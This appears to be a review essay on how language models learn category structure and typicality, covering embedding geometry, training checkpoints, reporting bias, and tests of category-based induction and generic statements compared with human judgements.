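Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used this result to explain how "is a" relations, such as a bird being an animal, appear in embeddings. They assumed that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy occur together more often, and found that the association fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words. From this they proved that the first pattern varies only with how general a word is, and that the strongest patterns after it divide the hierarchy from the top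 down. The first division might separate plants from animals, and later ones might separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

The prediction held well for word2vec embeddings of many 15-word hierarchies sampled from WordNet. It also held for the output vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score each possible next token. In both cases, the match was much better than with shuffled words. The same calculation reproduced the near-right angles between broad concepts and their refinements that Park and colleagues had found, so a model can have that geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchies.

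Nava and Wyart describe finished embeddings, while *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) examines the order in which a model learns them. The paper uses a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, which records whether the word ever follows that context in the training text. Under simplified conditions, the time needed to learn a pattern in this table is again proportional to 1/s.

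Zhao and Thrampoulidis also trained a small two-layer transformer on sentences such as "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". It could tell animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, but learned finer groups, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and the 200th. The mathematics applies less directly to large models because it uses squared error instead of the loss that language models normally minimise, and assumes that vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. They say it is an open question how the transformer's design fits into the theory.

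Neither extension explains much about typicality. In Nava and Wyart's idealised hierarchy, robin and penguin could both be one step below bird. The theory would then predict that "robin" and "penguin" occur with "bird" equally often, relative to how common each word is. Any real difference between them is part of the random variation that the proof leaves out. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's table records whether a word follows a context but not how often, so "robin" and "penguin" have the same entry for any context that both can follow, even if one follows it a thousand times more often.

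This second omission could matter in practice. In the theory, the part of a model's scores that depends on which words can follow a context keeps growing during training until it dominates the directions of the vectors. Cosine similarity would then barely reflect how often "robin" rather than "penguin" appears in a given context, although the model's probabilities still could. Nobody knows how close real models come to that limit.

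### Typicality can arrive with the category

Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as its position on the axis that separates its category from another. On the axis between birds and fish, the most typical birds are at one end and the most typical fish at the other.

The example below has six animals and three features, where 1 means yes and −1 means no. The last column gives each animal's position along the strongest pattern in the table.

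| Animal | Feathers | Beak | Flies | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, sparrow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 |
| Penguin | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 |
| Flying fish | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.95 |
| Salmon, trout | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.68 |

An animal's position is a weighted sum of its features. Feathers and a beak each have a weight of 0.66, while flying has a weight of 0.37 because it is a less reliable sign of being a bird in this table. The decomposition finds these weights without labels showing which animals are birds. Penguin is on the bird side, but only a little over half as far along as robin.

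This pattern has a singular value of 3.62. The only other pattern, which mostly separates animals that fly from those that don't, has a singular value of 2.21. The network therefore learns that robins are more typical birds than penguins at the same time as it learns to separate birds from fish. It learns the rest of the difference between robins and penguins later.

So the theory predicts that a model will be slow to learn distinctions that have little to do with the contrast between categories, such as which of two equally typical songbirds has a red breast. It doesn't predict that a model will learn categories first and typicality afterwards. Human typicality ratings probably depend both on information related to the contrast between categories and on information that has little to do with it, and Saxe and colleagues matched the general pattern of human behaviour rather than particular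 ratings. Still, if a trained model has good categories but almost no typicality, the order of learning in this theory can't fully explain why.

### Checkpoints of real models

Shani and colleagues followed OLMo-7B, an open decoder, through 57 checkpoints (copies saved during training) from step 1,000 to step 557,000, or about 4 billion to 2.5 trillion tokens. The model's AMI, its chance-corrected agreement with human categories, rose quickly from near zero to about 0.45. The researchers report that it reached this level, 80% of its final value, within the first 10% of training. But they also report that the rapid phase ended at step 100,000, 18% of the way through, so the exact timing is uncertain. AMI then improved slowly while the layer with the highest score moved from 29 to 23.

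The researchers interpret the best layer's move towards the middle of the network as the model finding a more efficient organisation. But the best layer is the one with the highest of many scores, and the scores fluctuated a lot between checkpoints. If several layers score about equally well, a small change can shift the maximum by six layers. The researchers also found a fast phase followed by a slow one in their compression score, in how sparse the model's internal activity was, and in its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions its vectors use. Many quantities follow this pattern during training, so the similar timing is weak evidence that one process drives them all.

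The early rise in AMI fits the theory, but it doesn't show whether broad distinctions come before fine ones. Shani and colleagues scored only one level of grouping and didn't track typicality across the checkpoints. AMI would have risen in the same way whether the model learned typicality before, with or long after the categories. A proper test would compare, across the same checkpoints, how well the model captures the split between living and non-living things, categories such as bird and furniture, and typicality within each category.

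*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) tested finer judgements by comparing distances between words' input embeddings with people's similarity ratings, at 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. In Pythia, agreement with the ratings for one set of 999 word pairs came close to its final level within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. Results for OLMo were very similar. Graded similarity therefore appeared early as well, although ratings of pairs from across the vocabulary don't show whether a model can make distinctions within a single category, such as ranking 50 birds.

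The embeddings also became much better at representing similarity than association. Pythia's final correlation with human ratings was 0.56 for word pairs chosen for their similarity, like car and truck, but 0.21 for pairs that are merely related, like car and road. GloVe's correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. GloVe did better than the decoders in Shani and colleagues' typicality tests on the two larger datasets, even though the decoders' stronger emphasis on similarity should make their embeddings a good place to look for categories.

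A possible reason is that the embeddings kept changing long after their agreement with human similarity ratings levelled off. Words of similar frequency rank moved gradually closer together throughout training. Differences in frequency can hide typicality in a cosine score, so the score could get worse late in training even if the model still encoded typicality as well as before. Calculating typicality at each checkpoint, with and without a correction for frequency, would show whether this happens.

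### When late learning becomes a loss

In Saxe and colleagues' network, every pattern eventually reaches full strength, including those the network starts learning late. After training, the hidden layer gives fine distinctions more weight relative to broad ones than the original features do. In the first example, canary and salmon differ on two features while canary and oak differ on four, so the squared distances are 2 and 4. In the hidden layer, the squared distances are 2 and about 2.7.

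Fine distinctions disappear if the hidden layer is too small. With only two numbers per item, the network can learn what all four items share and how animals differ from plants, but canary and salmon end up with the same vector. Language models also have a shortage of dimensions, with only hundreds or thousands for tens of thousands of tokens. But this shortage is unlikely to explain their low typicality scores, because Word2Vec has 300 dimensions and scored higher than decoders with several thousand.

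Too few training examples may be a better explanation for some words. Training directly updates a token's input embedding only when that token appears in the training text. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency and compared their final embeddings with the random ones they started from. Only the 100 most common words had lost all trace of their starting positions. Less common words changed more each time they appeared, but they appeared too rarely for this to make up the difference.

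Many of the items in the classic typicality studies are rarer than any of those 1,000 words. If part of the vector for "wren" is left over from random initialisation, this noise would distort comparisons between birds more than comparisons of birds with furniture, because birds differ less from each other. This explanation would fit the weak typicality scores of static embeddings. It is less convincing for later layers, where a model can combine a noisy vector with everything else it has learned. Researchers could test it by checking whether typicality scores are better for common words, or whether they improve when similarity scores are averaged over several training runs of the same model with different random starting points.

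### Compressing text and compressing categories

Another argument that models lose fine distinctions comes from describing training as compression. Conklin and colleagues measured how much information a model's internal vectors (Z) carry about the text it has read (X) and about the text that follows (Y). Following the information bottleneck, they score a model by

optimality = I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z)

which approaches 1 as the model approaches their limit.

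As OLMo 2 7B trained, its vectors first gained information about the text that comes next. Once the model's prediction error began to level off, the vectors lost information about the input and the score moved towards the limit. The 32-billion-parameter version did the same. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase, but its score then moved slowly away from the limit.

These measurements rely on approximations. Conklin and colleagues considered at most four tokens at a time, estimated the information from 10,000 samples of web text, and used a simpler and looser limit than the full information bottleneck. Earlier studies of small networks also reached different conclusions about whether the second phase is general. Saxe and colleagues found in 2019 that it could depend on the type of nonlinear function in the network, and another group found that networks could sometimes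 generalise without it.

Across 47 open models, optimality had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. Information about the following text alone had almost no correlation with performance (0.08). In better models, a smaller share of the information was about the current token and a larger share was about the words before it.

This analysis doesn't show that models merge the members of a category, because it uses only text as input and doesn't include categories in the calculation. A good compression keeps distinctions that help prediction, however fine they are. Suppose "sofa" and "couch" are equally common and lead to the same continuations. Giving them the same vector saves 1 bit and loses no information about what comes next. Now suppose "robin" and "penguin" are also equally common, but "robin" is always followed by something about gardens and "penguin" by something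 about ice. Merging them also saves 1 bit, but it loses 1 bit of information about what comes next. If prediction is weighted heavily enough, the model will merge "sofa" with "couch" but keep "robin" and "penguin" separate.

The smaller share for the current token could lower typicality scores in later layers, even though the model keeps a separate input embedding for each token and can use it in other sentences.

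### What text leaves unsaid

Predicting text rewards some knowledge of typicality. Suppose that in a certain context people write "robin" 90% of the time and "penguin" 10%. A model that has learned only that both are birds gives each a probability of 50% and has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that has learned the proportions has an average loss of 0.47 bits. But these proportions reflect how often people mention each bird in that context, and people don't write about things in proportion to how typical they are.

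Writers often leave out obvious facts, which researchers call reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example that "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe". Similarly, few writers have a reason to mention that a robin can fly, but they do have a reason to mention that a penguin can't. The word "penguin" may therefore appear near "fly" and "bird" more often than expected for such an atypical bird, which would bring its vector closer to that of "bird" in any method based on counting neighbouring words.

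Children face a version of this problem too. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) cites a study called *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical*. But children can also see robins flying, while a model trained only on text has to learn what is normal from what people choose to mention.

People can sometimes infer from a remark that what it describes is unusual. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) gives the example of someone saying that Mary went to a restaurant and adding, "She ate there!" Since people normally eat at restaurants, a listener may conclude that Mary often doesn't. People with stronger reasoning abilities draw such conclusions more often. The paper cites research from 2024 in which language models failed to draw them. A model with that weakness could take remarks about exceptions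 at face value, though newer models may have overcome it.

Reporting bias doesn't remove all information about typicality from text. Word2Vec learned only from text, yet the similarities it found between words partly matched people's typicality ratings. Text also contains general statements such as "birds can fly", and people have compiled large collections of common-sense facts that ordinary writing leaves out. The bias is more likely to distort what models learn about typicality than to prevent them from learning it.

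A model's probabilities are hard to interpret because a sentence can be improbable when it describes something rare, when it describes something impossible, or when nobody would bother to write it. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether language models give higher probabilities to possible events than to impossible ones. One example compared sentences in which a cure was discovered by a doctor, by a medication or by a stamp. When the possible event was unusual, the models didn't reliably give it a higher probability than an impossible one.

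Training small models on controlled text could separate the effect of reporting bias from that of the training process. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with obvious facts added, such as that robins fly, while keeping the number of mentions of each bird equal. If typicality improved only in the second model, the problem was probably in the original text. If neither model showed typicality in cosine similarity but both answered questions about it correctly, the problem would more likely be the measure.

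## Tests of whether models reason with categories as people do

A model could learn from text that robins are more typical birds than penguins without using that information for anything else, whereas people use it to guess which birds share a property. Someone who hears that robins have sesamoid bones, and knows nothing else about these bones, will probably expect sparrows to have them too and be less sure about penguins. Psychologists call this category-based induction. It is a good test for language models because researchers can choose a property that the model has no facts about, so its answer has to come from what it has learned about the animals.

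### How people extend a property

In 1990, the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues described 13 patterns in such judgements. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, tested 11 of them on people and models, including these five:

| Pattern | Stronger argument | Weaker argument |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Robins and bluejays have it, so sparrows do | Robins and bluejays have it, so geese do |
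| Typicality | Robins have it, so all birds do | Penguins have it, so all birds do |
| Diversity | Hippos and hamsters have it, so all mammals do | Hippos and rhinos have it, so all mammals do |
| Non-monotonicity | Flies have it, so bees do | Flies and orangutans have it, so bees do |
| Inclusion fallacy | Robins have it, so all birds do | Robins have it, so ostriches do |

The last pattern is a fallacy because ostriches are birds. If all birds have the property, ostriches must have it, so the claim about ostriches must be at least as likely as the claim about all birds.

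Osherson and colleagues explained the patterns with the similarity-coverage model. For a conclusion about one kind of animal, it gives the strength of an argument as

strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

Similarity is how much the conclusion animal resembles the closest animal in the evidence. Coverage is the average of this resemblance over all members of the smallest category that includes every animal mentioned. The weight α is between 0 and 1. When the conclusion is about a whole category and all the evidence comes from it, coverage alone gives the strength.

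Suppose there are only four birds. Robin and sparrow have a similarity of 0.9. Each of them has a similarity of 0.5 to duck and 0.2 to penguin, and duck and penguin have a similarity of 0.5. Every bird has a similarity of 1 to itself. With α at 0.5, the strengths are:

| Argument | Strength |
|---|---|
| Robin, so all birds | 0.65 |
| Penguin, so all birds | 0.48 |
| Robin and sparrow, so all birds | 0.68 |
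| Robin and penguin, so all birds | 0.85 |
| Robin, so sparrow | 0.78 |
| Robin, so penguin | 0.43 |

The typicality effect appears without typicality ratings as input. A fact about robins is better evidence about birds than a fact about penguins, because robins resemble more birds. Once robins are included, however, adding penguins strengthens the argument more than adding sparrows, which contribute little beyond robins. The inclusion fallacy also appears, since a fact about robins supports a conclusion about all birds more strongly than one about penguins, even though penguins are birds. Adding orangutans to flies as evidence weakens an argument about bees, because the smallest category that includes all three is animals instead of insects, and flies and orangutans cover the range of animals poorly.

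A language model with human-like similarities could therefore reproduce much of this behaviour without storing any definition of a bird.

### Passing a property down to members

Property inheritance is reasoning from a category to its members. If all birds have a property, robins and penguins must both have it. But in experiments by Sloman (1998), people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than to penguins, even though they agreed that both were birds.

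In *COMPS*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) tested inheritance in 22 models, the largest with 6 billion parameters. They checked whether each model gave "can fly" a higher probability after a sentence about a robin than after one about a penguin. A harder version introduced an invented animal: "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." The hardest version added a second invented animal, a penguin called a dax, and tested whether the model linked flying to the wug or the dax.

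| Test (animals only) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Robin or penguin | 67.1% |
| A wug that is a robin or a penguin | 68.9% |
| Wug and dax, with the dax mentioned first | 59.2% |
| Wug and dax, with the dax mentioned last | 47.2% |

GPT-J, the largest model, scored about 24% on the last test, where guessing would score 50%, so it usually assigned the property to whichever animal had been described most recently. Larger decoders did worse than smaller ones on this test. Misra and colleagues didn't give people the same test, though few adults would find it hard.

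Instruction-tuned models from 2024 did much better on a related task. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) tested four of them, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Half of the 4,032 pairs were a category and a real member, and the rest were a category and a non-member, either similar (bird and bee) or dissimilar (bird and cabinet). The models answered 79% to 90% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and on how the researchers measured similarity.

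Similarity also affected the answers. The probability of a "yes" correlated at 0.59 to 0.68 with similarity scores derived from people's odd-one-out choices, and at 0.26 to 0.42 with scores derived from text. These figures overstate the effect of similarity apart from membership, because members tend to resemble their category more than non-members do. But even among members alone, the models were on average more likely to answer "yes" for similar items than for dissimilar ones, as Sloman's participants were. Sloman didn't ask people about non-members, so half of the pairs have no human data for comparison.

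Rodriguez and colleagues then looked inside the models for the part of their internal state that represents whether one thing is a kind of another. They copied candidate parts from one question into another. If a part represents category membership, copying it from a question about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the answer from "no" to "yes". With the similarity scores from people's choices, the best candidates produced the expected answer in 80% to 85% of cases. The rate fell to 63% to 67% when the researchers used only dissimilar members and similar non-members.

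The researchers concluded that the models don't keep category membership separate from similarity. That is plausible, but the models probably make more mistakes on these difficult pairs, which would lower the score even if they kept the two separate. The drop was only about 3 to 5 points with the text-based similarity scores.

### Comparing inductive judgements with people's

Han and colleagues gave 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles to 110 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked which argument in each pair was stronger. GPT-3.5 often responded to superficial features, such as which argument came first. GPT-4 agreed with people about similarity and typicality in all three domains.

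The people in the study didn't show the diversity effect, and in two of six comparisons they preferred the less diverse evidence. GPT-4 did show the effect for conclusions about all mammals and all birds, so it followed the published pattern more closely than the people did. Comparing a model only with the published pattern would have missed this difference.

GPT-4 differed most from people on arguments like the one about flies and bees. Adding an orangutan made the argument stronger for GPT-4, and its explanations often included the mistaken rule that more examples always help. People usually found the argument weaker with the orangutan added. One explanation, which Han and colleagues find appealing, is that people assume the evidence comes from someone trying to be helpful, who wouldn't mention an orangutan if they knew the property was special to insects.

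In a second experiment, 610 people rated 1,168 arguments one at a time. For conclusions about a particular animal or vehicle, GPT-4's ratings matched people's nearly as well as the similarity-coverage model's did when that model used human similarity ratings. But for arguments from one mammal to all mammals, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's.

That result is surprising because GPT-4 had passed the typicality test for mammals in the first experiment. That test compared very typical mammals with very atypical ones, while the second experiment covered the whole range, so GPT-4 may have captured only large differences in typicality. Alternatively, Han and colleagues suggest that the training that made GPT-4 more cautious may also have made it reluctant to generalise to a whole category. This would fit with GPT-3.5 having done better on arguments of this kind. Both models are now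 several generations old, and current ones may behave differently.

### What makes "birds fly" acceptable

"Birds fly" is a generic, a statement about a kind that leaves open how many of its members it applies to. Generics allow exceptions, so someone who infers from "birds fly" that a particular bird can fly will drop that conclusion on learning that the bird is a penguin. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this default reasoning, in which new information can make people withdraw a conclusion that was reasonable before.

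How common a feature is doesn't fully determine whether people accept a generic. They accept "lions have manes" but reject "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. Ryu and colleagues (2022) explained such cases with two ratings. Prevalence (P) is how likely a lion is to have the feature, from 0 to 100. Cue validity (C) is how likely an animal with the feature is to be a lion, from −3 to 3. They found that people's acceptance (A), also from −3 to 3, roughly followed

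A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

If having a mane and being male each have a prevalence of 50, and their cue validities are 2.5 and −2, the formula gives 1.84 for "lions have manes" and −1.13 for "lions are male". The last term makes prevalence matter less for distinctive features, which is why people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" even though few mosquitoes do.

Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, asked 12 models for the same three ratings. On 64 statements about features, the models' prevalence ratings had correlations of 0.38 to 0.85 with people's, and their acceptability ratings had correlations of 0.47 to 0.83. Here are five of the models:

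| Model | Prevalence | Cue validity | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Qwen 3.8 Flash reasons before answering and belongs to the newer of the two Qwen generations among the larger models. Its prevalence estimates matched people's best, but its acceptability judgments matched second worst. A model can evidently estimate how many ducks lay eggs much as people do and still differ from them about which generic statements sound right.

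Prevalence and cue validity explained 55% of the variation in people's acceptability ratings but only 3% to 42% in the models'. Noise probably explains part of this gap, because the human figures are averages over many people while each model gave one whole number per question. When Abassy and colleagues used averaged ratings of prevalence and cue validity, all 12 models combined the two in the same direction as people, though usually more weakly.

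The best predictor of whether a model accepted a generic statement was its own rating of the statement's factual accuracy. This could be a real difference from people, but nobody has asked people the same question about accuracy. The models were also no more likely to accept a statement because it described a striking or dangerous feature, though some theories say people are. This difference may also be smaller than it looks, since a 2026 study of people found that danger mattered only for features of intermediate prevalence.

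### Sensitivity to wording and context

Generics also affect how people generalise. In a 2002 study by Gelman and colleagues, children from the age of four and adults were most willing to extend a new property to a particular bear after hearing that "all bears" had it, less willing after "bears" and least willing after "some bears". Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated the experiment with models that accept pictures. They first checked that the models could recognise the animals and understood "all" and "some", as Gelman and colleagues had done with their participants. Only two of ten models clearly passed, and both showed the same order as people. The models' internal representations of statements with "every bear" were close to those of statements with "all bears", so the models weren't relying only on the exact words.

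Models have more trouble when the context gives a reason to expect an exception. For example, a model should give "fast" a lower probability after "airplanes with broken engines are" than after "red airplanes are", where the added detail is irrelevant. Mun and colleagues found that Pythia and OLMo 3 models did this only about half the time, regardless of model size.

The models had much higher pass rates for ignoring irrelevant details, rising from 71.4% for the smallest Pythia to 95.5% for two of the larger ones, but this isn't good evidence of generalisation. A model passed if "fast" was at least about as likely after "airplanes are" as after "red airplanes are", so a model that never extended the feature to red aeroplanes would have passed every time.

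Mun and colleagues also trained a small model on children's stories and sentences about invented kinds, such as the "pezzdens", which are fast. Adding a supporting detail made the feature more likely in 3% of comparisons when the training sentences only repeated the plain fact, and in 62% when they linked the feature to its circumstances. So a model's inflexibility may partly reflect how its training text described a category. These tests had no human participants.

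### Teaching a model an invented taxonomy

When a test uses real animals, researchers can't easily rule out that the model has read the answer or something close to it. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this by inventing eight things, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", and arranging them in a tree of two groups of four, each made up of two pairs. Things that were closer in the tree shared more properties, which were also nonsense words. The researchers continued training Pythia and OLMo 2 models on ordinary text mixed with sentences that stated these properties but never described the tree.

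Besides the properties that both members of a pair shared, one member had a property that the training text never gave to its partner. The trained models gave this property a higher probability for the partner than the properties of more distant things. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. Predicting text was therefore enough to produce category-based induction.

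The models' internal states had the same structure. Clustering them recovered the whole tree for OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it for Pythia 160M, but couldn't do so before the training. This fits the theory of Saxe and colleagues, in which things with shared features develop similar internal vectors.

More general training beforehand made the effect stronger, but larger models showed it less than smaller ones given the same text. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise the separate facts so quickly that they need the categories less. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the small set of facts tested made up only 2% to 4% of the text, so the result doesn't show that larger models generalise less about birds.

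The learned categories were also flexible. When a prompt repeatedly grouped the same things differently, the models began to extend properties according to the new grouping. Likewise, people judge birds differently when they take another point of view.

This experiment can't test the effect of typicality. Everything in the tree has one close relative, two more distant ones and four very distant ones, so nothing is a more typical member of its group than anything else. An uneven tree, in which some things share few properties with their group, would show whether models treat a typical member as better evidence about the others.

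### Like answers and like organisation

A model can give the same answers as people without organising its knowledge as they do. Two programs could both judge the six arguments about robins and penguins as people do, one by looking up people's answers in a stored list and the other by calculating answers from similarities between the birds. If both are then given new information that raises the similarity between ducks and penguins from 0.5 to 0.9, the second program's rating of "penguin, so all birds" rises from 0.48 to 0.58, while its rating of "robin, so all birds" stays at 0.65. The first program's answers don't change. To find out how knowledge is organised, researchers have to look at how changing one part of it affects other judgements.

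Most of the tests with real categories measure only answers, so GPT-4's choices between arguments and the acceptability ratings of generics could match people's for many reasons. In COMPS, when models chose wrongly between two categories such as robin and penguin, they still chose correctly between a wug that was a robin and a wug that was a penguin in 41% of cases. Misra and colleagues took this to suggest that models can get the right answer without the knowledge it should depend on, although guessing would produce more such cases.

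Different tests of the same category can also give different results. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study in Italian, models differed from people in which examples of a category they listed. But the models did fairly well at judging that an example people often name, such as a glass tumbler, is more typical than one people rarely name, such as a shot glass.

Evidence about how models organise categories comes from experiments that change a model's internal states or teach it something new. Sobotka and colleagues taught models a new property, and the models generalised it according to structure they had already learned. Abassy and colleagues shifted the internal states of six smaller models in the direction associated with prevalence, which made the models accept generics more readily. Shifts in the directions for cue validity and factual accuracy had the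 same effect, while a shift towards "claims too much" made the models accept generics less readily. These six models therefore use such information when they judge a generic.

That still doesn't mean models organise categories as people do. Researchers can't change a person's internal sense of prevalence to test its effect, so theories of how people organise categories also depend mostly on people's answers. People are also less systematic than a taxonomy would imply. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that people's success at logic problems depends heavily on what the problems are about. A model that is less likely to extend a property to penguins than to robins breaks the rules of a taxonomy, but Sloman's participants broke those rules too.

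### Whether relations between words are enough

Researchers also disagree about what any of these results could show about meaning. Lake and Murphy argue in *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) that word meanings have to connect to perception, goals and beliefs. People use "robin" to report what they see, to ask for something or to tell others what they think is true. On this view, a model that ranks birds correctly from patterns in text has captured part of how people use the word but lacks much of what they mean by it.

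Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply to the objection that a model trained only on text can't have meanings because its words don't refer to anything. They argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of justice, prime numbers and quarks, which nobody perceives directly. A text-trained model could learn such roles, and Piantadosi and Hill say researchers can check whether it has by examining how its internal states relate to one another.

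If Lake and Murphy are right, connecting a model to perception should change its concepts. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a language model and a version of it further trained on images. The models read a description of a scene, then answered questions that replaced a word from the description with a broader one, such as "dog" with "animal". In six of the seven pairs, the version trained on images did better, even though the task contained no pictures. But when the researchers asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did equally well. The similarities between concepts were also nearly the same for both models in each pair, with correlations of at least 0.95.

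Images improved how models used their categories but barely changed the categories themselves. This counts against the idea that a model needs perception to learn which things belong to which category. It is a weak test of Lake and Murphy's view, though, because text often states which things are animals. The models in Qin and colleagues' study also learned from text first, whereas children see dogs before they can read about them. Other findings fit Lake and Murphy's view better. Llama 3 70B had the most trouble with odd-one-out choices that depended on colour or texture, and models that could name colours from RGB values did badly with coordinates that reflect how colours look.

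The induction tests give little evidence about goals and beliefs. Researchers use meaningless properties like "daxable" to stop models from recalling facts, but this also removes any reason to care about the answer. Someone deciding whether a mushroom is poisonous has such a reason, and may generalise more cautiously. The argument about flies and orangutans comes closest to what Lake and Murphy have in mind, if people judge it by asking why a speaker would mention an orangutan. GPT-4 disagreed with people on arguments of this kind when the conclusion was about a particular animal, but agreed with them when an odd example appeared in an argument about all mammals or all birds.

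Piantadosi and Hill judge models by whether relations between their internal states resemble relations between human concepts. The invented taxonomy result supports their account, since models formed the right relations from text alone and used them to draw new conclusions. The weak typicality scores in Shani and colleagues' study count against a close match with people, because a robin's closeness to "bird" should, in their view, carry meaning. But those scores depend on cosine similarity, and other methods have recovered fine distinctions that it misses. Unless the theory specifies which relations matter and how closely they have to match, its supporters can attribute almost any poor result to the measure.

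Piantadosi and Hill argue that models capture important aspects of meaning. A model could do that without being like a person, because it could have a rich set of related concepts in which penguins were the central birds. Lake and Murphy could accept every successful induction test and still say that something is missing. The two pairs disagree partly about whether recognising a robin in the garden belongs to the meaning of "robin" or is a separate ability, and a test made entirely of sentences can't resolve that.
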